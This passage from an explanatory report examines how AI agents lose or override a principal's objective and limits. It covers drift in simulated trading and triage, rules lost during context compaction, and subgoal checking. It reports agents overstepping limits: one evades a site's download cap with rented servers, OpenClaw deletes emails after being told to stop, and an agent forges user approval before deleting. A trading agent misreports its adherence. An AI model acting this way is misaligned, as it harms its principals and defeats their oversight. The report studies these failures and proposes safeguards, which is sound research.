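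These rules were made for people, and courts decide afterwards whether a human agent's understanding was reasonable. A language model can't pay damages, and a later verdict won't restore a deleted database, so a person or system has to judge whether an AI agent's understanding is reasonable during the run.

### When a workaround becomes a different task

Suppose a statistics site lets each visitor download 20 files a day, and the charity's agent needs 200. The agent rents ten cheap servers with different internet addresses and downloads 20 files through each. The data is public, the cost is under £300 and the goal hasn't changed. But the director asked for data collection, and the agent is now evading a publisher's restriction.

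Soto (2026) addresses this kind of departure in *When One Task Becomes Another*, arguing that an agent can keep a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority granted for the original task. A monitor that checks only whether the agent is still working on waiting times would find nothing wrong.

Soto proposes external reauthorization whenever the task changes materially, so that the surrounding system decides whether a new action is permitted, rather than leaving it to an agent driven to finish. She also separates "task-lineage" failures from "scope-identification" failures and argues that they need different controls. The first term seems to mean that the agent loses track of which task justified an action, and the second that it knows the task but misjudges what the task allows. A record of where each subgoal came from would help with the first, but the second would need a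 clearer statement of the limits.

The word "materially" in her proposal is hard to apply. If the agent decides what counts as a material change, the remedy depends on the judgement it was meant to replace. If the harness decides, it needs detectable signs, such as a new account, a payment, a message to an outsider or an attempt to get around a refusal. A rule about payments would catch an agent that rented servers, but one that reached the same files through a free proxy might not trigger any rule. Very sensitive rules would catch more such cases, but would also bring back the burden of frequent checks.

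Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains why approvals can miss this kind of change. People authorise tasks and software permits individual operations, but harm occurs in outcomes. A user might approve 47 operations, each reasonable on its own, without seeing what they lead to together. In the download example, approving "rent a server" ten times wouldn't mean approving the plan.

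Huang's own cases support the argument less well. In one, taken from a Fortune report, an investor using Replit's coding agent wrote his limits in capital letters, and on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records. Huang attributes the deletion to a series of unchallenged operations, but a simple rule against deleting records could have prevented it.

Huang also draws a strict test from a delegation framework by Google DeepMind. An instruction defines a task only if someone can formally specify the expected outcome; otherwise it grants a licence. By that standard, the charity's request and most military missions are licences. The test is a useful warning about vague requests, but armies and courts show that people can limit what a delegate may do without fully specifying the result.

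*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that works out which operations a user's task implies, down to details such as the amount of a transfer, and asks the user about anything else. Working out the operations is easier for "pay this invoice" than for "report on waiting times", which implies no particular list of web pages.

### Does it help to state the purpose?

The case for stating the purpose is that it guides choices nobody foresaw. An agent that knows about the trustees' decision can tell that a missing region matters more than a missing hospital. Without that information, it has to guess what the report is for or do whatever is convenient.

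But a purpose also gives the agent a way to justify exceeding a limit. It might reason, perhaps correctly at every step, that the trustees need the best evidence, that the download restriction exists only to protect the site from overload, and that ten servers downloading at a modest rate won't overload it. This argument gets stronger as the purpose sounds more important, so a director who adds that patients are suffering while they wait may make the problem worse.

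The same reasoning is sometimes right, as with the trauma patients' equipment. A workable rule is that the agent can reason from purpose to choose between permitted actions, but if that reasoning favors an action outside its limits, the agent can only ask the director about it. She may know why the limit is there, and she can lift it if she agrees with the reasoning.

Leaving out the purpose wouldn't remove the risk. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, cites two earlier benchmarks in which coding agents often went beyond underspecified instructions. These results don't isolate the effect of stating a purpose, and military doctrine and agency law can't show what that effect is in language models. Until someone measures it, the safest course is to state the purpose and have the harness enforce the most important limits, so that a persuasive argument can't override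 them.

### The charity's brief, written twice

As a bare instruction, the brief might read:

> Write a report on hospital waiting times. Use public data only. You have three days and can spend up to £300.

A fuller version would separate the parts:

> The report's purpose is to help our trustees choose two regions for a service that advises patients waiting for hospital treatment. It is finished when it compares regions by the time from a family doctor's referral to treatment, identifies the two with the longest waits, and explains any missing figures. I need it within three days. Use only data that anyone can download without an account, and spend no more than £300. Don't accept terms or contact anyone in our name. Don't get around a website's restrictions or print figures based on fewer than ten patients. Ask me if you need to go beyond these limits, if parts of this brief conflict, or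 if you learn something that could change the trustees' decision. Continue with other work while you wait.

The difference affects which data the agent chooses. Suppose the tidier dataset covers all 12 regions but starts the clock too late, while the other counts from the family doctor's referral but covers only nine. An agent with only the bare instruction has good reason to use the tidier one. If it has the fuller brief, it uses the referral data for nine regions and explains the gap for the other three. It also tells the director about the gap, since one of those three could belong in the top two.

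She finds referral figures for the missing regions, and by the second evening the agent is still reconciling hospital codes. The two longest regional averages are 26 and 25 weeks, and the next is 19. The unresolved codes could move any average by at most two weeks. With only the bare instruction, the agent might continue for the sake of accuracy, but the fuller brief lets it see that the same two regions would still have the longest averages, since the second would be at least 23 weeks and the third at most 21. It therefore stops reconciling and starts writing.

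The agent then reaches the detailed tables behind the registration form. Anyone can register for free, so an agent given only the instruction could reasonably call the data public and sign up. The purpose in the fuller brief also favours getting the tables, but the limits rule out registering. So the agent sends the director the licence terms, explains what the tables would add, and carries on with the draft.

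The fuller brief still has gaps. A publisher might sell a regional table for £40 to anyone with a bank card, without requiring an account. The budget seems to cover that, but buying the table may mean accepting the publisher's terms in the charity's name, so the agent would have to ask about that too.

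## Do subgoals displace the original goal over a long task?

The charity's director writes her brief once, but her agent spends most of the three days on subgoals such as finding datasets and matching hospital codes. A subgoal displaces the original goal if the agent keeps pursuing the subgoal, or keeps its results, after it has stopped serving the original goal.

### How a means becomes an end

Sociologists have described the same thing in offices. A clerk may enforce a filing rule meant to speed up claims even when it delays a claim, because the clerk has come to treat following the rule as the goal.

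*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a related process called intrinsification, in which something people want because it leads to something else (an instrumental goal) becomes something they want for its own sake (an intrinsic goal). Money is a common example. Having it usually coincides with getting something pleasant, so the brain comes to associate the two, and eventually acquiring money can feel rewarding to someone who has nothing in particular to buy.

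Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, might have a similar effect. If larger datasets usually went with higher scores on its training tasks, a model might learn to gather data even for questions that need very little. Hendrycks and colleagues call their discussion of goal drift the most speculative part of their paper, and note that goals can drift this way only if an agent keeps adapting after training.

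The charity's agent doesn't adapt in that sense, since its weights stay fixed during the run, but its prompt does change. After 150 rounds of matching hospital codes, the prompt contains 150 examples of that task and one short request for a report. If those examples distract the agent from the report, the effect should disappear when the harness clears the prompt, whereas an intrinsified goal would persist in every later job.

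Training may still affect which subgoals attract an agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a simulated grid where it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. The agent succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the now useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. A plausible reason is that keys usually matter in the games and stories that models learn from.

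### The trading experiment

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describe *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as the first comprehensive evaluation of goal drift over long tasks. They had language models manage a fictional fund's investments one quarter at a time, using tools to look up companies' emissions and trade shares. The system prompt set the agent's lasting goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In the examples they give, heavy emitters grew by around 9% a quarter and clean companies by 1% or 2%, so no purchase could serve both goals.

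They compared four settings:

| Setting | What the agent faces | Quarters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Its goal, an empty portfolio and no interference | Used for comparison |
| Adversarial pressure | News and emails that favour the opposite goal but never order it to switch | 30 |
| Goal switching | A temporary goal first, then a return to the lasting one | 10 after the switch |
| Both | The same switch, followed by pressure to go back to the temporary goal | 10 after the switch |

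Goal switching is closest to the charity's situation. The agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, which would qualify it for large environmental investments. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached that size, so it had to keep checking. Arike and colleagues set in advance when this would happen and varied the length of the profit phase from two quarters to 64.

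They measured drift in two ways. The action score concerns new money. If *a* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its lasting goal, and *a*₀ is the share in the baseline run, then

action score = *a*₀ − *a*

The inaction score concerns old holdings. If *h* is the share of the final portfolio still in shares that suited the temporary goal, and *h*₀ is the baseline share, then

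inaction score = *h* − *h*₀

For example, if an agent invests 60% of its budget in line with its goal, compared with 80% in the baseline, its action score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

A transcript that Arike and colleagues reproduce shows both kinds of drift in one quarter. The agent had returned to cutting emissions, but planned to split its $21.3 million budget equally between two clean companies and two oil companies. The oil shares weren't on sale, so it put half the money into the clean companies and left the rest unspent. After these purchases, about $348 million of its $637 million in shares was still in heavy emitters. Earlier that quarter, the agent had described the fund as adhering to its emissions priorities. If this quarter were the whole test, and the baseline agent had put its entire budget into clean companies and held no heavy emitters, the action score would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and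 the inaction score 0.55 − 0 = 0.55.

In both scores, any difference in the other direction counts as zero. The researchers applied this rule to each of 20 pairs of runs before averaging, so a model that varied randomly around its baseline would still score slightly above zero.

### Results by model

Under pressure alone, the amount of drift depended heavily on how the goal was worded. When the prompt simply told the agent to maximise profit, final action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. With emissions as the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. The pressure messages were most effective when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for instance by describing pensioners who would benefit from higher returns.

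Goal switching was harder, even though every agent had the stronger wording. All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested new money correctly without added pressure, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old shares it failed to sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions.

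The 240 runs are not fully independent, because Arike and colleagues recorded a single profit phase for each model and started its scored runs from that history. A different history might have given a different result.

At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. The answers broadly matched the scores. But after the longest profit phases without added pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both scores and was less likely to state a drifted goal, so asking an agent about its goal may not reveal drift.

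### What caused the drift?

Arike and colleagues tested three explanations with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one ingredient to see whether an effect remains.

The amount of text between the original goal and the current decision doesn't alone explain the results. To test this, the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a unit of text such as a short word). If distance were the cause, drift should have stayed about the same, but it was much lower on every measure except Haiku's inaction score.

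Drift might also come from pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever behaviour it finds in its context. This time the researchers kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random text. A model that only copied its earlier replies would produce more random text and fail to use its tools, which would give it the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected.

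This evidence for pattern-matching is only suggestive. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge, though they still call pattern-matching the primary mechanism. Copying nonsense is also different from copying a strategy, and a model vulnerable to the first could still notice that its reason for buying oil shares no longer applied.

The last explanation was that some models restate the lasting goal while working on the temporary one. To test this, the researchers swapped histories between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, and GPT-4o mini, the least steady. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Sonnet had action scores above zero for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of the individual differences were again not significant, and Sonnet remained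 much steadier than GPT-4o mini with either history.

### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment between December 2025 and February 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the whole portfolio at each step, so an agent that strayed could return to a drift score of zero. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit.

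Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from the goal over 30 steps, and continued for ten more. The system prompt still stated the right goal, so the instruction wasn't lost in the handover. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually identified the correct goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

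The earlier drift model helps explain how an agent can pass one test and fail the other. An agent that starts on course and has no bias (*b* = 0) stays on course whatever its correction strength *k*, so an ordinary run can't show whether it would recover from a mistake. In a takeover, the agent starts off course. Ten decisions would reduce a departure of 0.5 to 0.17 if *k* = 0.1, but only to 0.41 if *k* = 0.02. Qwen and Gemini moved further off course, as if they were taking their target from the history instead of the system prompt.

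This matters in practice because harnesses often divide a long task between models. If the charity used a cheap model overnight and a better one during the day, the better model would continue from whatever the cheap one had done. But the experiment can't show how common the problem is, because every takeover under pressure continued from the same GPT-4o mini run.

Results were similar when the agents had to switch goals, first cutting emissions and then returning to profit. The newer models recognised when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards, though Qwen and both versions of Claude drifted more. In another test, the models took over from GPT-4o mini after a 32-step emissions phase and ten more steps in which GPT-4o mini should have returned to profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The others typically invested new money for profit but kept the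 old environmental shares. In a run without a takeover, Qwen called two of its shares "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

Some of this drift may come from confusion about the instructions. Menon and colleagues had added a line to the prompt explaining that the budget included money already invested. GPT-5-mini fully followed the goal after a takeover only when the prompt included this line, and then it did so consistently. With the line, most other models improved only slightly or stayed the same, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more.

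In tests by Menon and colleagues, how well a model obeyed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above user messages, was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. The system prompt set a profit goal, and a later user message asked for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini and the standard version of Claude usually followed the user, despite resisting drift better than Qwen in several other tests. The hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions to follow, so it does not cover the influence of an agent's own past actions, which are not instructions.

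### The same test in a hospital

Menon and colleagues tested whether the results would carry over to another setting by having agents order the queue in an emergency room. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while messages about deaths and bad publicity pressed the agents to put the sickest first. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient came first. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, there are four pairs. If one uninsured patient were ahead of both insured ones and the other were last, two pairs would be in the wrong order and the score would be 0.5.

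Most newer models again drifted little, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude were less steady. Models recovered much better after a takeover than they had in the trading test, and only Qwen drifted notably under pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five simulations of each kind and can't rule out other causes. The result is also harder to interpret because a model that moves a dying patient ahead of an insured one may be acting on its own values rather than losing track of its objective.

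They also reversed the agents' goal partway through some trading runs, which is closer to testing whether an agent will accept a change of objective from its principal.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either trading experiment on models released since mid-2026, so it is unclear whether inherited drift is still a problem for the strongest agents.

### Checking a subgoal against its parent

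An agent can't easily tell whether a subgoal still serves its parent goal if it has no record of why it adopted the subgoal. Suppose the charity's agent decides to estimate waits for the three regions without referral figures. It could record this in a file outside the prompt:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Subgoal | Estimate referral-to-treatment waits for three regions |
| Parent goal | Identify the two regions with the longest waits |
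| Reason | One of the three could be in the top two |
| Premise | Nobody has published referral figures for these regions |
| Finished when | The estimates show whether any of the three could be in the top two |
| To undo if dropped | Remove the estimates and the charts based on them |

The completion test refers to what the parent goal needs, not to a fixed margin of error.

If the director then finds the missing figures, the premise no longer holds, and the agent should replace the subgoal with one to add her figures to the comparison. It should also drop anything that existed only to support the estimates, such as a search for population data. The record includes the last entry because agents in the trading tests resumed their lasting goal but kept shares they had bought for the temporary one. The equivalent mistake here would be to use the director's figures in the text but leave the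 old estimates in a chart.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not carry out its plan, so the agent needs to make these checks as it works.

### How much a completed subgoal proves

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how well completed subgoals predict success. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide web tasks into subgoals, then compared the subgoals an agent completed with the final outcome. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded (precision), and 60% of the successful runs had completed every subgoal (recall). The other 40% of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal, usually because the agent had found another valid route.

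A full checklist is therefore good evidence of success but not proof, and forcing an agent to complete every item could make it abandon a better route. The proportion of subgoals completed was a more useful measure of progress. It ranked a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same kind of validation to refine the prompts that generated the subgoals.

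One failed run shows how a subgoal can look complete when it isn't. The agent had to find where a television series called *The Chair* was filmed in Pennsylvania. Its first subgoal was to find the right Wikipedia page and identify the college, and its second was to look up the college on a map. At the third step, the agent opened the page for a 2007 film with the same title. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it had opened a page about *The Chair*.

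More often, agents got stuck partway, repeating the same actions. This accounted for 42% to 49% of failures across the three models that Wang and colleagues analysed. In their remedy, the agent reviews its history at each step, marks which subgoals it has achieved, and makes a new plan if a required one is incomplete. This raised Gemini's success rate by about ten percentage points on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. However, the same model does the work and marks the subgoals, so it could repeat a misreading in both roles.

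They also rewarded subgoals in training, which raised the success rate of a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, from 6.4% to 43.0%. But rewarding a means is also how intrinsification might begin. A standard safeguard is potential-based reward shaping, which rewards changes in progress:

*r*′ = *r* + *γΦ*(next state) − *Φ*(current state)

Here *r* is the reward for finishing the task, *Φ* is an estimate of progress, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. With *γ* = 1, moving from *Φ* = 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.3 to the reward, and slipping back subtracts 0.3. The extra reward over a whole run depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so the agent gains nothing by circling, unlike the boat that kept hitting the same targets. Wang and colleagues claim that their subgoal rewards don't bias the agent against the final objective, but acknowledge that their version relaxes the assumptions behind the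 mathematical guarantee.

### When the planner and the worker disagree

Many harnesses use one model to set subgoals and another to carry them out. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (September 2026), using models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They tested the models on grid-based games, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which a program could check the true position of every object.

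In 85% of failed runs, the two models disagreed at least once about the state of the game, such as which column a box was in. The worker failed to follow its subgoal in only 31%. Disagreements also occurred in 83% of runs in which the worker always followed its subgoals, so a harness that checks only whether the worker is pursuing its subgoal would miss many of them.

Since disagreements were so common, the 85% figure alone doesn't show that they caused the failures. Li and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled test, in which they gave workers subgoals that had become impossible and measured how often the workers returned them to the planner. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 0.4% of the time. When it also received the relevant facts about the game, the rate rose to 94.5%, while random statements in the same format had no such effect. The model could evidently give up an impossible subgoal when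 it had the relevant facts.

ConPAct requires the planner and worker models to each report the state of the game in a fixed format before the worker acts. If the reports conflict, the harness pauses the game and has the models discuss the disputed facts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the related GPT-5.6 Terra as worker, this raised the success rate on MiniGrid, a set of grid tasks, from 38.6% to 54.4%.

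The charity's agent could use a similar check for facts such as how many regions have referral figures, but "the trustees have enough evidence to choose" would be harder to reduce to a fixed set of values.

### How realistic are tests with two competing goals?

The trading agents had to choose between two goals, and no purchase could serve both, while a stream of messages pushed them towards the wrong one. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent is unlikely to face such a stark conflict. The researchers also assigned the temporary goal, told the agent to ignore its lasting goal in the meantime, and specified when to switch back. The charity's agent instead chooses its own subgoals, and often nobody has decided when they should end.

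However, some of these differences should make the tests easier than real work. The lasting goal was explicit, and the right purchase was nearly always clear. A model that fails these tests has a real weakness, but one that passes may still drift when the conflict is subtle and no prompt warns it about the switch. Good scores also call for caution because some models in Menon and colleagues' tests showed signs of recognising that they were being evaluated. The scores, good or bad, are not estimates of how often deployed agents drift.

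Work on coding agents is somewhat closer to ordinary use. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models instructions that conflicted with values such as security or privacy, and used code comments to pressure them to break the instructions. Violations tended to increase over time, and agents broke instructions that opposed security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported them. This suggests that drift isn't limited to simulated funds, but the study tested whether an agent's values override an instruction, not whether a subgoal replaces its parent goal. Its analysis of what caused the drift was also limited.

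*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gives the agent one task in the prompt rather than two competing goals. The temptation to take a shortcut comes from the agent's surroundings, such as deadlines, logs and policy documents. In two versions of the test, the agent has permission to take the shortcut, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one. Because permission is the same in both, comparing them shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on how useful the shortcut is.

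A similar design could test displacement more directly. An experimenter could let an agent choose its own subgoals on an ordinary task and then make one of them pointless. In the charity's case, the missing referral figures that the agent was estimating could appear on the second morning on a site it was already using. The experimenter would count how many more decisions the agent spent on its estimates and check whether any estimates were still in the finished report.

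## What survives when the objective is summarised or handed on?

The objective given to the charity's agent can be shortened in two ways. When the agent's context window fills, compaction replaces the history, including the director's brief, with a summary that the agent works from afterwards. When the agent gives part of the job to a second agent, called a sub-agent, it writes a new brief, usually shorter than the one it received. In both cases, a model decides what to leave out, and the agent that works from the result can't see what is missing.

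Suppose the summary on the first evening reads: "Comparing regional waits from family doctor's referral to treatment. Nine of 12 regions done. Next, find more detailed tables." This is accurate, and the agent could continue working from it. But it omits the rule against accepting terms in the charity's name, and the detailed tables are behind a registration form.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent removed hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. In a post quoted by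 Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Yue said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue says that her large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Confirming it would require examining the summary or rerunning the session with the rule restored, and the news accounts describe neither. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out.

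The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This doesn't rule out her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule, so the agent could have given the same answer even if it had lost the rule. But a lost rule doesn't explain why the agent continued after she messaged it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, an inbox of 460 emails and a nearly identical instruction. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval afterwards in 30. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the rule (37%) and two of the 25 in which the summary had kept it (8%).

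The sessions weren't fully independent, because the researchers made 20 compacted histories and continued each with five different phrases, such as "Keep going." The experiment shows that compaction can cause such deletions, but not that it caused Yue's.

### Rules before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay* (June 2026), Chen tested the effect on more models and more kinds of rule. Each episode starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then works through a series of harmless tasks, the harness compacts the history, and the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes all the necessary details, so missing information can't be the reason an agent doesn't carry it out. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

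Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. No model broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In a second run, with five of the models and six repetitions of each task, the violation rate rose by an average of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). Other conditions showed that someone who can place text in an agent's context can deliberately make its summary more likely to omit a rule.

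To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained it. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes in which the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 in which it didn't. When Chen gave the models no rule at all, they took the forbidden action in only 47% of episodes, so the other 62% of those 315 episodes doesn't mean that agents partly remembered the rule.

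A more direct test used GLM-5.1. The model broke a rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was added back to the same summary. It also never broke the rule when the rule stayed in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations. But 5,900 tokens is short for an agent that works for days, so this test can't show how well a model would follow a visible rule in a far longer history.

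Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organisational rules but by only six for safety norms. Five of the nine tasks used organisational rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, and the other four used safety norms, such as not destroying a live database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break a safety norm even if nobody mentions it, because their training covers it, but they can't learn from training that a particular charity doesn't want anyone accepting terms in its name.

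### What makes a rule more likely to survive?

Chen also had three models work from one another's summaries. This table shows how often the agents broke the organisational rules, with 15 episodes for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

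GLM had seemed unaffected by the problem because its own summaries prevented violations. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules in 53% of episodes. The choice of summariser affects the violation rate most, but the choice of agent also has a large effect. Averaged across agents, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser. Averaged across summarisers, it ranges from 29% to 55% depending on the agent. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent is therefore a little too strong.

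As Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

Where a rule is placed also affects how well it survives compaction. Many harnesses don't compact the system message, and rules placed there lost none of their effect. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. So if the director types "don't accept terms in our name" into the chat, the rule is more likely to be broken after compaction than if her harness puts it in the system message.

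A principal usually gives her brief at the start, which also makes it more likely to be lost in summarising. Wang and colleagues inserted rules at different points in histories of 100,000 tokens. On histories full of tool use, their best open summariser kept 36% of the rules inserted at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what summaries leave out in ordinary use. They extracted 269 of users' stated requirements from 44 real coding sessions and had a model check whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

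The researchers' explanation is that an agent can recover the goal, but not the limits, from its own files. The charity's draft has a chapter for each region, so an agent that reads it can tell that its task is to compare regions. But nothing in the draft shows that the agent mustn't register for websites.

This also means that the loss can go unnoticed when the result is good. When Salle and colleagues varied how early the harness compacted the history, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But in their tests on rebuilding software, the first summary lost on average about one of the task's three rules against cheating, even though the harness's instructions were to preserve constraints. They didn't find that losing these rules caused the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

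### Rules after several summaries

Long runs involve repeated compaction, and each new summary starts from the previous one. If a rule survives each compaction with probability *s*, and the compactions are independent, the probability that it survives *n* of them is

*P*(*n*) = *s*ⁿ

For Chen's longest summaries, *s* = 0.88, so a rule survives five compactions with probability 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53. A 90% chance of surviving five would require *s* ≈ 0.98. In the ten-day campaign by Nijkamp and colleagues, the agent lost its context 47 times. If its rules had depended on a chain of 47 summaries with *s* = 0.88, each rule would have had about a one in 400 chance of reaching the end.

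The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, because some rules are more durable than others. Suppose that 88% of rules always survive and the other 12% disappear at the first compaction. The first compaction would still remove 12% of rules, but the remaining 88% would survive all five.

In the software tests by Salle and colleagues, the first summary lost 31% of the rules. If every rule faced that risk independently at each compaction, fewer than 3% would remain after ten, but about 36% did. One reason is that the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Also, not every run lasted ten compactions, so the later figures come from a different mix of runs.

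Rules still became scarcer as summaries accumulated. When Chen repeated the compaction, violations rose from zero to 78% after four rounds.

### Pinning the rules

The most direct remedy is for the harness to store the rules separately and copy them word for word into the prompt after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test on three models, pinning didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

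Pinning only works for rules that are explicitly stated, so it can't preserve an unstated expectation such as not embarrassing the charity. Agents can also be persuaded that a pinned rule no longer applies. When a fake operator message cancelled the rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as one that the conversation couldn't override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes to the rules need a channel separate from the text the model reads.

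Wang and colleagues used a small model to select what to pin. It reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting rule into a register. The registers kept 90% to 95% of rules, depending on the type of session, while the summaries kept 1% to 12%. With the register added, a model chose the compliant answer to two-option questions at least 93% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing.

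The register might still miss some of the charity's rules. It is meant to record only what would still apply if the user moved on to an unrelated question, and the small model could treat "public data only" as specific to this report. It also reads only the user's messages, so it wouldn't record a publisher's limit on downloads.

### Files, reminders and checks

An agent can also keep its objective in a file on disk, because compaction only changes the prompt. OpenClaw has a memory file for this purpose. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue's instruction was only in the chat until the agent added it to the file after the deletions.

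A file helps only if its contents get back into the prompt. Chen's rules did badly as memory entries because the harness loaded them once and then compacted them along with everything else. Salle and colleagues tried saving the entire history to disk before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Having the harness reload a short file of rules after every compaction is therefore safer than relying on the agent to search a long history.

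Restating the objective at intervals is simpler but weaker. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

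With a reminder every 60 decisions, the agent would work for an average of 30 decisions without a rule that compaction had dropped. It can accept a licence in a single decision, so the best time for a reminder is immediately after compaction. The reminder also has to use the original wording, because one taken from the latest summary would repeat the summary's omissions.

The last remedy, used in *Slipstream* (2026), is to check each summary against the original history before discarding the history. Chen notes that work on compaction, including *Slipstream*, has aimed to preserve task accuracy or speed and hasn't measured whether rules survive. The checker can also be wrong. When Chen had three models judge the same summaries, pairs of them agreed between 62% and 83% of the time, and one model marked the rule as missing from every summary. Some summaries, such as the encrypted ones in Codex,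 can't be checked from outside at all.

Developers could also train models to hold on to their instructions, but a principal can use pinning, files and reminders with any model.

### How the ten-day agent kept its place

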